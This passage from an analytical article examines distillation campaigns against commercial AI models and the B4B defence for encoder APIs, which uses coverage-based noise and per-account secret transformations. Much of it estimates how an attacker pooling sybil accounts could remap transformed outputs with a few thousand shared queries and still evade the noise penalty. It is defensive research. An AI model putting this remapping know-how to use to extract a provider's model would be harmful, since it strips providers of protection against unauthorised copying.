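OpenAI has disclosed less evidence. It says that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, but Johnson notes that the announcement cites no technical evidence for this. OpenAI told the reporter that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

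The NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's name outside China. They add that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Some of the details seem inconsistent. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. These include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, both long after the original R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they do not say so. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, so nobody needs an account to collect its outputs.

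China's Ministry of Commerce replied on September 9 that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The Americans also call distillation legitimate and object to the fraudulent accounts and the lack of permission, so the second half of the reply does not answer their objection. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's September figures.

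Independent researchers also objected to US officials' claim in July that Moonshot had distilled an American model to build Kimi K3. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited the model's own technical innovations. The agencies' advisory repeated the claim in September and named Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, as the source. Anthropic's report from the same month gives little support for Fable 5 as the source, because it states that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed in one ten-day period went to Opus, a less capable line of models.

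Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a study, led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that got several Chinese models to stop giving their usual descriptions of themselves. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its maker. This suggests that their training data contained text from American models, but such text is widespread on the internet, so a developer could collect it without querying anyone's API. The study therefore provides no evidence about how many accounts a developer used.

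### How much did the copies gain?

Anthropic says that Alibaba used the collected transcripts to help train three versions of Qwen. It also reports, without giving figures, that distillation in its own research brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the accused companies' development strategy. They infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which are evidence of how much the companies wanted the outputs but only indirect evidence of how much they gained from them.

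Measuring the effect of the collected outputs directly would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with them and one without. Only the accused companies could make this comparison for their own models, and they have no reason to publish the result.

The number of exchanges is a poor substitute, because many exchanges never became training examples. Zhipu used most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it over ten days to clean up outputs it had already collected. Xiaomi used some of its exchanges to have Claude judge the quality of answers. DeepSeek's total in the February count was 150,000, but that many well-chosen exchanges might be more useful than millions of routine ones.

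### Chat models instead of encoders

These campaigns targeted chat models, whereas B4B protects encoders. The evidence about accounts should still apply to encoders, since companies that sell them also bill and limit customers by account, but the evidence about what attackers ask for may not.

B4B relies on a thief's queries ranging more widely than an honest customer's. The campaigns against Claude concentrated on a few skills, such as coding, tool use and reasoning, and Anthropic treats a large volume of requests in a narrow area as a hallmark of distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to prompt and how often. A penalty for wide-ranging queries might therefore affect such a campaign no more than it affects an ordinary specialised customer, even if a single account sent all the queries.

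The three US agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. To do this, a provider must know which accounts to suspect, and an account that has sent four prompts provides very little evidence. Transforming every account's outputs would avoid this problem. It might also hinder a company that buys mixed transcripts from a reseller, because the company may not know which account produced which answer.

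## How does transforming each account's outputs stop them from being pooled?

The provider applies a different secret transformation to the encoder's representations for every account, so it doesn't have to work out which accounts belong to an attacker. An account's transformation never changes, so the customer can use the representations much as before. But an attacker who combines representations from several accounts into one training set ends up with contradictory data.

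In B4B, each query q goes through four steps:

1. The encoder computes the representation r = f(q).
2. The provider marks r's bucket in the account's coverage table.
3. The provider adds the amount of noise that the coverage calls for.
4. The provider applies the account's transformation T and returns the result, which is T(r) if the noise is negligible.

The provider draws T at random when the customer opens the account and keeps it secret. Because the provider tracks coverage before applying T, the same 4,096 buckets work for every account. For SimSiam, a full matrix with 2,048 × 2,048 entries takes up about 17 megabytes, so a million accounts would need about 17 terabytes (own calculation). A provider can avoid this by storing only the short random seed that generates each matrix.

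Dubiński and colleagues require T to keep the representations useful for honest customers and to be hard for an attacker to reverse. There is a trade-off between these requirements. Returning r unchanged would give no protection, while returning random numbers would protect r completely but be useless to customers.

The idea that some changes leave representations useful came from work on disguising stolen encoders. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues, 2022) considers a thief who shuffles the numbers in each representation, or applies a linear transformation, so that the owner won't recognise the copy. The disguise helps the thief only if the encoder still works. In B4B, the provider applies the same kinds of change.

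### The families of transformations

B4B has five basic families of transformations. The table gives our own example of what each could do to a representation with only three numbers, r = (2, −1, 3).

| Transformation | What the provider does | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | multiplies r by a matrix and adds a vector | (5, 1, 4) |
| Pad | appends constants | (2, −1, 3, 7, 7) |
| Add | inserts constants at random positions | (7, 2, −1, 7, 3) |
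| Shuffle | changes the order of the numbers | (3, 2, −1) |
| Binary | records on which side of several random boundaries r lies | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Pad and shuffle | appends constants, then changes the order | (7, 3, 2, 7, −1) |

An affine map has the form T(r) = Ar + b. In the example, the rows of A are (1, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and b is (4, 0, −1). A must be invertible, so that someone who knew A and b could recover r exactly. Otherwise T would lose information that a customer might need.

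Padding and adding give little protection on their own. The constants are the same in every reply to an account, so anyone who compares a few replies can spot and delete them. Shuffling is harder to undo. Guessing the right order is hopeless, because the number of ways to order 2,048 numbers has nearly 5,900 digits (own calculation). But an attacker who can learn the order from examples doesn't have to guess, so the number of possible orders is a poor measure of how safe the shuffle is.

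The provider can also combine the families, for example by padding, shuffling and then applying an affine map. Dubiński and colleagues point out that this increases the number of possible transformations. It doesn't produce a new kind of transformation, however, unless binary codes are involved. Shuffling is multiplication by a matrix with a single 1 in every row and column. Padding with constants c is

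(r, c) = Mr + (0, c),

where M copies r and leaves zeros below it. Apply any number of these steps in a row, and the result is still a matrix times r plus a fixed vector. Stacking them therefore hides the format better from someone who looks at the replies by eye, but a method that can handle affine maps in general can handle all of these combinations too.

Binary codes are different because they discard information. Every r on the same side of all the boundaries gets the same code, so nobody can recover r exactly from its code, even with the key. B4B assigns buckets in a similar way, using 12 random directions to get a bucket number. A code needs many more boundaries for a customer to tell cats from dogs with it, and Dubiński and colleagues adjusted the length of their codes to preserve the information in the representations.

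They also suggest alternatives, such as rotations or an extra neural network layer. The provider could train this layer to keep representations accurate in the buckets that customers use often and let them deteriorate elsewhere. That would hurt an attacker who explores the whole space, but also an honest customer with an unusual task.

### Why the pooled replies conflict

On an ordinary API, the attacker's training set consists of pairs (q, f(q)), whichever account sent the query. With per-account transformations, account k contributes pairs (q, Tₖ(f(q))), so a copy trained on the pooled pairs has to learn several functions at once.

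If r is again (2, −1, 3), account 1 might return it as (3, 2, −1) and account 2 as (−1, 3, 2). If the attacker divides the pictures randomly between the accounts, the copy can't tell from a picture which format its target will have. A copy trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average, (1, 2.5, 0.5), which matches neither account's output and leaves a squared error of 6.5, however many pictures the attacker collects. With a single format, the error could fall to zero.

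More accounts make the conflict worse. If K accounts return vectors of the same length that point in unrelated directions, the smallest possible average squared error is

(1 − 1/K) × |r|²,

where |r| is the length of r. That is half of |r|² for two accounts and 90% of it for ten (own calculation). The average may still contain much of the information in r, so the conflict makes the copy harder to train without necessarily making it useless.

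An attacker can instead split queries by subject, sending only animals from account 1 and only vehicles from account 2. Each kind of picture then has one consistent target, and the copy can learn one format for animals and another for vehicles. But the position of a dog's representation relative to a truck's then depends on two random keys instead of on what the encoder learned. A customer who wants to use the copy to sort photos of both would have to work with two formats.

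Transformations don't protect against an attacker with a single account. A copy trained on that account's replies learns T(f(q)), which is about as good as f(q) for building classifiers. B4B relies on the coverage penalty to stop this attacker. With both measures in place, an attacker can get either noisy replies from one account or cleaner replies from several accounts, each in a different format.

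The way out is *remapping*, which means converting one account's outputs into the format that another receives. To learn the conversion, the attacker sends some pictures through both accounts as *shared queries* and compares the replies. For invertible affine maps, an exact conversion always exists:

T₁(r) = A₁A₂⁻¹(T₂(r) − b₂) + b₁.

The attacker knows only one of the quantities on the right, T₂(r). How well the defence works depends on how many shared queries the attacker needs to estimate the others.

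### Why an honest customer's classifier still works

The online shop that sorts product photos usually trains a linear classifier on its representations. For each class, such as "shoe", the classifier computes a score w·r + c, where w is a list of weights and c is a constant. It then picks the class with the highest score.

Now the shop receives T(r) = Ar + b. Choose new weights w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and a new constant c′ = c − w′·b. The new score is

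w′·(Ar + b) + c′ = w·r + w′·b + c − w′·b = w·r + c.

So for every linear classifier on the original representations, there is one on the transformed representations that gives exactly the same scores. The shop doesn't need to know A or b, because it fits the classifier's weights to transformed examples. With shuffling, the new weights are the old ones in a different order. With padding, the weights on the constants can be zero.

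The argument extends to a small neural network, since the first layer also multiplies its input by weights, which can compensate for the transformation. It doesn't extend to some other methods, such as decision trees, which test one number at a time. Shuffling the numbers doesn't affect a tree, but an affine map mixes them, so a test that used to involve one number may now involve all of them.

An equivalent classifier also has to be one that training can find. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) explains why this is easier for some transformations than for others. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps. Suppose that a step on the original representations would be −ηg, where g is the gradient and η the step size. On representations multiplied by A, the step has the same effect as

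−ηAᵀAg

would have had on the original ones. If A is a rotation or a shuffle, AᵀA is the identity matrix and a linear classifier learns in exactly the same way. Other matrices stretch some directions more than others. If A stretches one direction ten times as much as another, training moves a hundred times as fast along it, and may stop before it has made much progress in the slow direction. Penalties on large weights, which many customers use to prevent overfitting, also treat w and w′ differently.

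A provider should therefore avoid matrices that stretch the space very unevenly. In *WET*, Shetty, Xu and Lau (2024) watermarked OpenAI's text embeddings by multiplying them by one secret matrix for all users. To make the matrix easy to invert accurately, they put a few random weights in the first row and made each further row by shifting the previous one. On four text-classification tasks, accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the accuracy with an earlier watermark, which changes only the embeddings of texts containing certain words.

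Accuracy began to fall when each new number combined more than about 100 of the original ones. Shetty and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the embeddings. Another likely reason is that all their weights were positive, so new numbers that average many of the same original ones come out nearly alike. A provider could reduce this effect by using both positive and negative weights.

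### What honest customers lost in tests

Dubiński and colleagues trained linear classifiers on transformed representations from SimSiam and DINO without adding noise, so any loss of accuracy comes from the transformation alone. STL10 is another collection of photos in ten classes, SVHN contains house numbers, and Fashion-MNIST contains clothing. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

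| Encoder and transformation | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam, none | 90.41 | 95.08 | 75.47 | 91.22 |
| SimSiam, affine | 90.24 | 95.05 | 74.96 | 91.42 |
| SimSiam, pad and shuffle | 90.40 | 95.34 | 75.47 | 91.38 |
| SimSiam, affine, pad and shuffle | 90.18 | 95.03 | 74.86 | 91.35 |
| SimSiam, binary | 88.78 | 94.72 | 68.42 | 88.91 |
| DINO, none | 94.51 | 97.98 | 70.66 | 89.98 |
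| DINO, affine | 94.25 | 98.05 | 69.77 | 89.68 |
| DINO, pad and shuffle | 94.72 | 98.07 | 70.44 | 89.91 |
| DINO, affine, pad and shuffle | 94.26 | 98.02 | 69.49 | 89.70 |
| DINO, binary | 92.96 | 98.03 | 59.53 | 88.26 |

Padding and shuffling barely reduce task performance, as the theory predicts. Affine maps reduce it slightly on some tasks, by at most 0.9 points, or 1.2 points when combined with padding and shuffling. Some transformed representations did slightly better than the originals, probably by chance.

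Binary codes, however, lower performance on SVHN by 7 points with SimSiam and 11 with DINO, so the claim by Dubiński and colleagues that the transformations do not harm honest customers is too strong for binary codes. This may be because both encoders learned from ImageNet's photos of objects and animals, where the shape of a digit hardly matters. The representations of a 3 and an 8 may then differ only slightly, and a code that records only which side of each boundary a representation falls on can easily lose that difference. If so, binary codes would most harm customers whose tasks are furthest from the encoder's training data.

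*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2025) tested affine maps and shuffling on graph neural networks, which process data such as social or citation networks and can return a representation for each member. In tests on four such models, shuffling lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Affine maps lowered it by 1.0 to 1.7 points for three of the models and by 4.2 points for the fourth, from 89.35% to 85.12%. Xu and colleagues describe all the losses as under 3%, which doesn't fit this last result.

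The results for that model also varied widely between runs, with a spread of 4.8 points, perhaps because some random matrices are much worse for customers than others. Average accuracy would not show this, and a customer assigned a bad matrix would be stuck with it. The provider could test each new matrix on a few standard tasks before assigning it to an account, or draw only from matrices known to stretch the space fairly evenly.

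### Search by similarity

Many customers use representations for search rather than to train a classifier. They store the representations in a database and look for the ones most similar to a new picture or sentence. Similarity is usually measured by either the distance between two vectors or their cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them.

A rotation R preserves both. As *VectorSmuggle* (2026) notes, it leaves the length of each vector and the inner product of every pair unchanged:

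(Ru)·(Rv) = u·v.

The search therefore returns the same results in the same order, as long as the stored vectors and the new query were rotated in the same way.

A general affine map can change the order of search results. Suppose a customer searches with a picture at (0, 0), and the database contains picture X at (1, 0) and picture Y at (0, 2). X is closer, at distance 1 rather than 2. Now let T multiply the first coordinate by 4 and leave the second unchanged. X moves to (4, 0) and Y stays where it is, so Y comes up first.

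| Transformation | Linear classifier | Distances | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle or rotation | preserved | preserved | preserved |
| Rotation plus an added vector | preserved | preserved | changed |
| Padding or adding constants | preserved | preserved | changed, unless the constants are zero |
| General affine map | preserved | changed | changed |

Adding the same vector to all of an account's representations preserves the distances between them, because the added vector cancels out when the customer subtracts one representation from another. It changes the angles between them, which depend on where the origin is, and usually increases their cosine similarity. If the original vectors all have the same length, as they do with many text encoders, ranking search results by distance still gives the original order.

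Customers can repair some of the damage themselves. If they measure distances relative to the spread of their own data in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance), they get the same results from r as from any invertible affine map of r. But this measure of similarity differs from the one the encoder's designers had in mind, and it may give worse results.

The tests of B4B and ADAGE measured classification accuracy. Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that simple classification tasks may not be enough to judge their transformed embeddings and that retrieval still needs testing. There is therefore little evidence about how much the transformations harm customers who use representations for search, although there are good mathematical reasons to expect problems with general affine maps.

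A provider with many such customers could use only rotations and shuffles. This makes the secret weaker, because rotations and shuffles preserve lengths and angles, which an attacker can exploit. *SHARD* (2026) tested a secret rotation of text embeddings that had first been compressed from d numbers to fewer. About d/2 known pairs of original and rotated vectors were enough to recover the rotation.

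### Keys, teams and databases

Even a transformation that fully preserves accuracy makes representations less portable. Today, a company can compute representations through one account and search them through another. With per-account transformations, the second account's queries would be transformed differently from the stored representations, so the search would return meaningless results. Researchers could no longer publish a collection of representations for others to query. A software firm could not train a classifier on its own account's representations and ship it to clients who use their own accounts.

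Large customers often have separate accounts for testing, for different departments or on different cloud platforms, and would need the provider to link these accounts and give them the same key. The provider would also have to combine the linked accounts' coverage. Otherwise an attacker could ask the provider to link sybil accounts and receive compatible representations with very little noise. A simple solution is to assign both the key and the coverage table to the paying organisation, as OpenAI already does with rate limits.

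Per-account transformations would also disrupt the resale of access to encoders. A reseller that spreads one buyer's requests over thousands of accounts would return representations in thousands of formats. The buyer could not build a working classifier or database from them, so the reseller would have to keep each buyer on one account. That would make the service less resistant to bans, because a buyer whose account was banned could no longer use the representations stored in its format.

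For the same reason, if the provider changes an honest customer's key, perhaps because it has leaked, the customer's stored vectors and any classifiers trained on the old format will no longer work with new queries. The nearest existing equivalent is an upgrade to a new encoder. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) explains that vectors from different models, or even different versions of the same model, cannot be mixed in one database. Recomputing the vectors for a collection of 138 million documents takes more than ten hours on eight H200s, which are expensive data-centre GPUs.

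Buying the vectors from an API may cost less than that suggests. Embedding the same collection would cost about $280 to $1,800 at the prices the paper quotes for OpenAI's embedding models (2 to 13 cents per million tokens), if the documents averaged 100 tokens (own calculation). The customer would also have to keep the original documents, rebuild the search index and retrain any classifiers.

Changing an affine key is easier than changing an encoder in one respect, because the provider knows both the old and new keys and can convert old vectors exactly. No exact formula converts one encoder's vectors into another's, and *When the Bill Falls* (2026) argues that reusing an old index only postpones the work of recomputing it. For 138 million SimSiam representations, the arithmetic for a key change would take a modern GPU less than a minute, although reading and writing over a terabyte of data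 would take longer (own calculation). Binary codes can't be converted this way because the old codes don't contain enough information to compute the new ones.

Customers may not need the provider's help. *Cost Scales with Change, Not Corpus Size* (2026) describes a method for encoder upgrades that runs a small set of documents through both encoders and calculates the rotation that best fits one set of vectors to the other. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) learns a rotation, a more general linear map or a small neural network that converts each new query into the old format, so the customer can keep using the old database. According to *When the Bill Falls*, searches with Drift-Adapter found 95% to 99% as many of the correct top-ten results as searches of a fully recomputed database, and the conversion took under ten microseconds per query.

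These methods convert between the outputs of two encoders that learned different things, so their conversions are only approximate. Conversion should be easier between two accounts on the same API, because they share one encoder and differ only in their keys and noise. Such a method could help an honest customer move a database to a new account, but it could also let an attacker pool the replies of sybil accounts.

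## How many shared queries does it take to undo the transformations?

If both keys are affine maps and the replies contain no noise, 2,049 shared queries are enough to convert everything one SimSiam account receives into another account's format. If the keys only shuffle the numbers, one shared query can be enough. B4B's noise makes the conversion less accurate. An attacker can average the noise out by sharing more queries, but this also fills more buckets, which adds more noise. This is a real obstacle for an attacker who needs thousands of shared queries, but some attackers may need only a few hundred.

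### An example with two numbers

Suppose an encoder returns only two numbers for each picture. The attacker sends three pictures through accounts A and B:

| Picture | Reply to account A | Reply to account B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Account B's replies are account A's, turned by 90 degrees and shifted by (2, 0). The attacker doesn't know this, but assumes that some matrix M and vector v convert each of B's replies y into A's reply x:

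x = My + v.

From picture 2 to picture 3, B's reply changes by (0, 1) and A's by (1, 0), so M must turn (0, 1) into (1, 0). From picture 3 to picture 1, B's reply changes by (1, 0) and A's by (0, −1), so M must turn (1, 0) into (0, −1). These two conditions determine M, and substituting the replies for any of the three pictures into the equation gives v = (0, 2). A reply of (p, q) to account B therefore corresponds to a reply of (q, 2 − p) to account A.

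If account B receives (0, 3) for a fourth picture, account A would have received (3, 2). The attacker can add (3, 2) to the training set without sending the picture through account A. They still don't know either account's key or the encoder's original output, but they don't need these to train a copy.

Two shared pictures would not have been enough, because they show only what M does to the difference between their representations. M could do anything to differences in other directions. Three pictures whose representations lie on a straight line would not have been enough either, for the same reason.

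### How many pairs it takes without noise

For representations of d numbers, M has d² entries and v has d, which makes d(d + 1) unknowns. Each shared query supplies d equations, so d + 1 shared queries are enough unless their representations all lie in a lower-dimensional flat subspace (the equivalent of the straight line). SimSiam returns 2,048 numbers, which makes about 4.2 million unknowns, so 2,049 shared queries are needed. DINO returns 1,536 numbers, so 1,537 shared queries are needed (own calculation).

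Adding padding and shuffling to an affine map doesn't raise this number, because the longer replies still vary in only d directions.

Rotations are hardly any safer. *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs* (Giannella, Liu and Kargupta, 2009) studies databases that their owners publish after applying a secret map that preserves distances. An attacker who can match some original records to their published versions can recover all the others exactly if the matched records are independent and outnumber the data's dimensions. With fewer matches, the attacker can often still make a close estimate. In a dataset with 16 dimensions, four known records gave a more than 80% chance of estimating another record with an error below 7%. Matching is easier for someone attacking an API, because they sent both copies of each picture and know which replies belong together.

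A shuffle takes far fewer pairs. Li and Lo (2009), in *Optimal quantitative cryptanalysis of permutation-only multimedia ciphers against plaintext attacks*, calculated how many known images reveal a secret rearrangement. The number is roughly

log_L(P),

where P is the number of positions and L the number of different values. A greyscale picture of 256 × 256 pixels has about 524,000 bits with only two possible values, so it took about 20 known pictures to undo a shuffle of the bits. The 2,048 numbers in a representation usually have nearly 2,048 different values, which brings the logarithm down to about 1. The attacker just looks for equal values in the two replies. Values that repeat, such as zeros, take more pairs to sort out, and so do values that lie closer together than the noise.

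### Binary codes have no exact conversion

Suppose each representation is a pair of numbers. Account A's code is 1 if the first number is positive, account B's code is 1 if the sum is positive, and each is 0 otherwise. B's code is 1 for both (2, −1) and (−1, 2), but A's code is 1 for (2, −1) and 0 for (−1, 2). So no formula can convert B's code into A's, however many queries the accounts share.

Longer codes allow better approximations. If the boundaries pass through the origin, more of them separate two representations when the angle between the two is larger. *Quantization and Compressive Sensing* (2014) explains that such codes roughly preserve angles but not lengths. An attacker could therefore use a long code to estimate a representation's direction, and then use that direction to estimate the other account's code.

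There is a limit to how much a longer code can reveal, however. *Robust 1-Bit Compressive Sensing via Binary Stable Embeddings of Sparse Vectors* (2011) shows that if the original data vary in only K directions, at most

2ᴷ × C(m, K)

of the possible codes with m bits can occur, where C(m, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from m. If representations varied in 20 directions, a code of 2,048 bits could carry at most about 179 bits of information, and doubling its length would add only about 20 more (own calculation). When Dubiński and colleagues tested remapping with a linear model, binary codes left the largest errors, even after 10,000 shared queries.

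### What noise does to the conversion

When the replies contain noise, no M and v fit all the pairs exactly, so the attacker picks the ones with the smallest total squared error. This is ordinary least squares. Put B's replies in a matrix Y with one row per shared query, add a column of ones to allow for the shift, and put A's replies in a matrix X. The best map is then

W = (YᵀY)⁻¹YᵀX.

*Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) uses this formula, without the shift, to convert one image encoder's output into another's. With 10,000 shared queries and 2,048 numbers per output, the calculation takes about 100 billion multiplications, or a few seconds on a laptop (own calculation). Dubiński and colleagues list computation among the costs of remapping, but for affine keys it adds a negligible amount to the cost of the queries.

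Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, gives the error of such a map. If the inputs follow a multidimensional bell curve and the noise has variance σ², a map that the attacker fits to n pairs adds an average squared error of

σ² × d / (n − d − 1)

to each number it predicts. For any other distribution of inputs, the error is at least σ² × d / (n − d + 1).

With exactly 2,049 pairs, the squared error is therefore at least 1,024σ², which makes a typical error at least 32 times as large as the noise. The map fits the pairs perfectly, including their noise, so it performs badly on new replies. With 4,000 pairs, the squared error falls to about σ², and with 10,000 to about a quarter of σ² (own calculation). So 2,049 pairs are enough for an exact map when there is no noise, but an attacker who faces noise needs more pairs to get an accurate one.

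Both accounts' replies contain noise, so for rotations σ² is roughly the sum of the two noise variances. Even a perfect map would leave noise in a converted reply, because it converts the noise along with the representation.

### How the penalty and the transformations support each other

The formula assumes that the noise stays the same as n grows, but B4B increases it with coverage. The following table (own calculation) combines the two effects for an attacker who shares varied ImageNet pictures. It assumes that the pictures spread evenly over 80% of the buckets, as in the earlier calculation of coverage. It also assumes that the keys are rotations, that every shared reply has as much noise as the last one, and that representations vary by much more than the noise in every direction.

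| Shared queries | Coverage of each account | Noise σ in the last reply | Typical error of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 38% | 0.0007 | 0.006 |
| 2,500 | 43% | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 48% | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 5,000 | 63% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 76% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

For comparison, when Dubiński and colleagues added constant noise with a σ of 0.1, an honest customer's accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 90.4% to 90.2%. An error of 0.005 should therefore do almost no harm, but an error of 0.4 might do a lot.

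Under these assumptions, the best number of shared queries is about 2,500. Each query beyond that adds more noise than it averages out. An attacker who has already shared 10,000 can still fit the map to the first 2,500 replies, which are the cleanest, but can't undo the coverage from all 10,000.

To undo the transformations, the attacker has to share varied pictures across accounts, which raises each account's coverage and so also adds noise to the replies the attacker wants for training. If three accounts that split the pictures by subject also share 2,500 varied ones, each account's coverage rises from about 27% to 55% and its noise from 0.0001 to 0.014. If they share 10,000, coverage reaches about 77% and noise 0.65 (own calculation).

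With 2,500 shared pictures, though, the noise is still too low to matter much. A provider could lower β, the coverage it considers too high, from 0.8 to 0.5, which would raise the noise for the same three accounts to about 4 (own calculation). When Dubiński and colleagues tried β = 0.5, an honest customer's accuracy on STL10 stayed at 95.1%, but they warn that this setting could harm customers with more complicated tasks.

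The order of the queries also matters. In B4B's two-account test, the attacker used the same first 10,000 queries on both accounts, so the map was fitted to the least noisy replies, and most of the training data was collected later, with more noise. An attacker who collected the training data first would have cleaner data but a less accurate map.

Sharing only pictures of dogs would keep coverage low, but these pictures also vary in fewer directions, which brings back the problem of the three points on a line. Mourtada proves that if the shared representations can all fall in a flat subspace, no method can guarantee a finite error outside it. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) shows how few directions similar pictures can vary in. It generated 3,000 variations of one CIFAR10 photo, represented each with 2,048 numbers, and counted the directions needed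 to account for 80% of the variance. The count was far below 2,048 and rose as the variations became larger.

However, a map that works only for dogs may be all the attacker needs. If account B sends only pictures of dogs, the attacker never has to convert its outputs for any other subject. Sharing some of these pictures with an account that otherwise sends different subjects adds to that account's coverage but not to B's.

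### Do representations use all their dimensions?

The figure of d + 1 shared queries is based on the assumption that all d directions matter, but in text encoders many seem not to. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) reports that keeping only the first quarter of each representation caused very little loss in performance on a range of tasks. For classification, two encoders did almost as well with 8 numbers per representation as with 3,584 or 4,096.

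They also estimated the *intrinsic dimension* of the representations, roughly the number of independent ways in which neighbouring points can differ. For encoders that take a task prompt and return up to 4,096 numbers, it was between 11 and 81, depending on the encoder and the prompt.

Even so, 82 shared queries might not be enough. Intrinsic dimension is measured along the curved surface on which the data lie, but a linear map has to cover every straight direction the data span. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one but spans two straight directions, and a curve that winds through the whole space could span all 2,048.

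Before sharing any queries, the attacker can look for the important directions in account B's replies with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. If k directions contain nearly everything useful, the attacker can fit a map to those alone with k + 1 pairs instead of d + 1. Whatever lies in the remaining directions acts as additional noise.

If 512 of SimSiam's 2,048 directions were enough, the map's squared error with 1,000 shared queries would be about the same as the variance of the noise. The three accounts that split pictures by subject would each cover about 41% of the buckets and get noise of only 0.001 (own calculation). B4B's two measures would then hardly reinforce each other, because the attacker could learn the map before the penalty became severe.

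*ALGEN* (2025) fitted a least-squares map between two different text encoders with 1 to 1,000 pairs and used it to reconstruct texts from their representations. Even the rough map fitted with about 30 pairs gave reconstructions that overlapped noticeably with the originals. Converting between two accounts on the same encoder is easier than converting between different encoders. But training a good copy of an encoder is harder than guessing part of a text, so 30 pairs would probably be too few for an attacker who wants a copy.

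Good image encoders may use more of their directions. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, tested 110 of them with a measure of *effective rank*:

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is direction i's share of the total variation, measured by singular values. If the representations vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the effective rank is k. Among encoders trained by the same method, a high effective rank was necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy on later tasks. An attacker who discards most directions of a high-rank encoder's representations may therefore get a worse copy.

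In *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, Li, Efros and Pathak (2022) trained small SimSiam encoders that output 512 numbers. With 5% of ImageNet or more, the outputs barely varied along roughly 80 directions. But the small encoder reached only 30.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.1% for the larger design that B4B protects, and the larger encoder probably has fewer such directions. It is publicly available, so anyone could compute its singular values and see how many shared queries a useful map would take.

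### What the shared queries cost

When a second account repeats a picture, the attacker pays for another reply without getting a new picture for the training set. With N queries in total, k accounts and s shared queries, the number of different pictures is

N − (k − 1) × s.

If each account can instead send q queries and nothing limits the total, N equals kq and grows with every new account. The table compares the two cases (own calculation).

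| Accounts | 100,000 in total, 10,000 shared | 100,000 in total, 2,049 shared | 50,000 each, 10,000 shared | 50,000 each, 2,049 shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90,000 | 97,951 | 90,000 | 97,951 |
| 3 | 80,000 | 95,902 | 130,000 | 145,902 |
| 6 | 50,000 | 89,755 | 250,000 | 289,755 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 81,559 | 410,000 | 481,559 |

Dubiński and colleagues use the assumptions in the first column and conclude that an attacker with ten accounts has no usable data after remapping. The attacker can still train on account A's replies to the 10,000 shared pictures, which need no remapping. But the other nine accounts add nothing new, so the attacker could have done just as well by sending 10,000 queries from one account.

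This conclusion depends on assuming both 10,000 shared queries and a fixed total. With 2,049 shared queries, ten accounts still provide more than 80,000 different pictures. If the total isn't fixed, each additional account adds 40,000 pictures even with 10,000 shared queries, so more accounts help the attacker.

A fixed total makes sense for an attacker who can make few queries. The last two columns describe encoder thieves better if they have resources like those of the companies accused in 2026. More pictures help only if the conversion is accurate enough for the copy to learn from them.

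### Hubs, chains and common sets

Dubiński and colleagues consider three ways for several accounts to share queries. All three involve (k − 1) × s repeated queries, so the formula above gives the same result for each. They differ in which accounts take on extra coverage and in which pictures each map must convert.

In the first strategy, account A acts as a hub and sends a sample of every other account's pictures. The others each send pictures of only their own subject and look like honest customers. Each map has to work for only one subject. For example, the attacker fits the map for vehicles to pictures of vehicles and uses it for nothing else. Dubiński and colleagues argue that the coverage penalty stops the strategy because the hub covers every subject.

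They are right if each map takes thousands of queries. With ten accounts and 2,049 shared queries per map, the hub sends more than 18,000 varied pictures and its noise reaches about 1. If 100 queries per map were enough, the hub would send only 900 of the other accounts' pictures, and its noise would stay at about 0.0002 or less (own calculation).

In the second strategy, the accounts form a chain. Account A sends some of B's pictures, B sends some of C's, and so on. No account covers much more than two subjects, so the coverage penalty has little effect. Dubiński and colleagues call this the most inconspicuous method but dismiss it as impractical, because the number of remappings "scales super-exponentially" with the number of accounts.

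They give no derivation, and the count is wrong. A chain of k accounts has k − 1 links with one map each. To convert C's replies into A's format, the attacker multiplies two matrices (leaving out the shifts):

M(C to A) = M(B to A) × M(C to B).

Ten accounts need nine maps. Even a separate map for every possible pair would make only 45.

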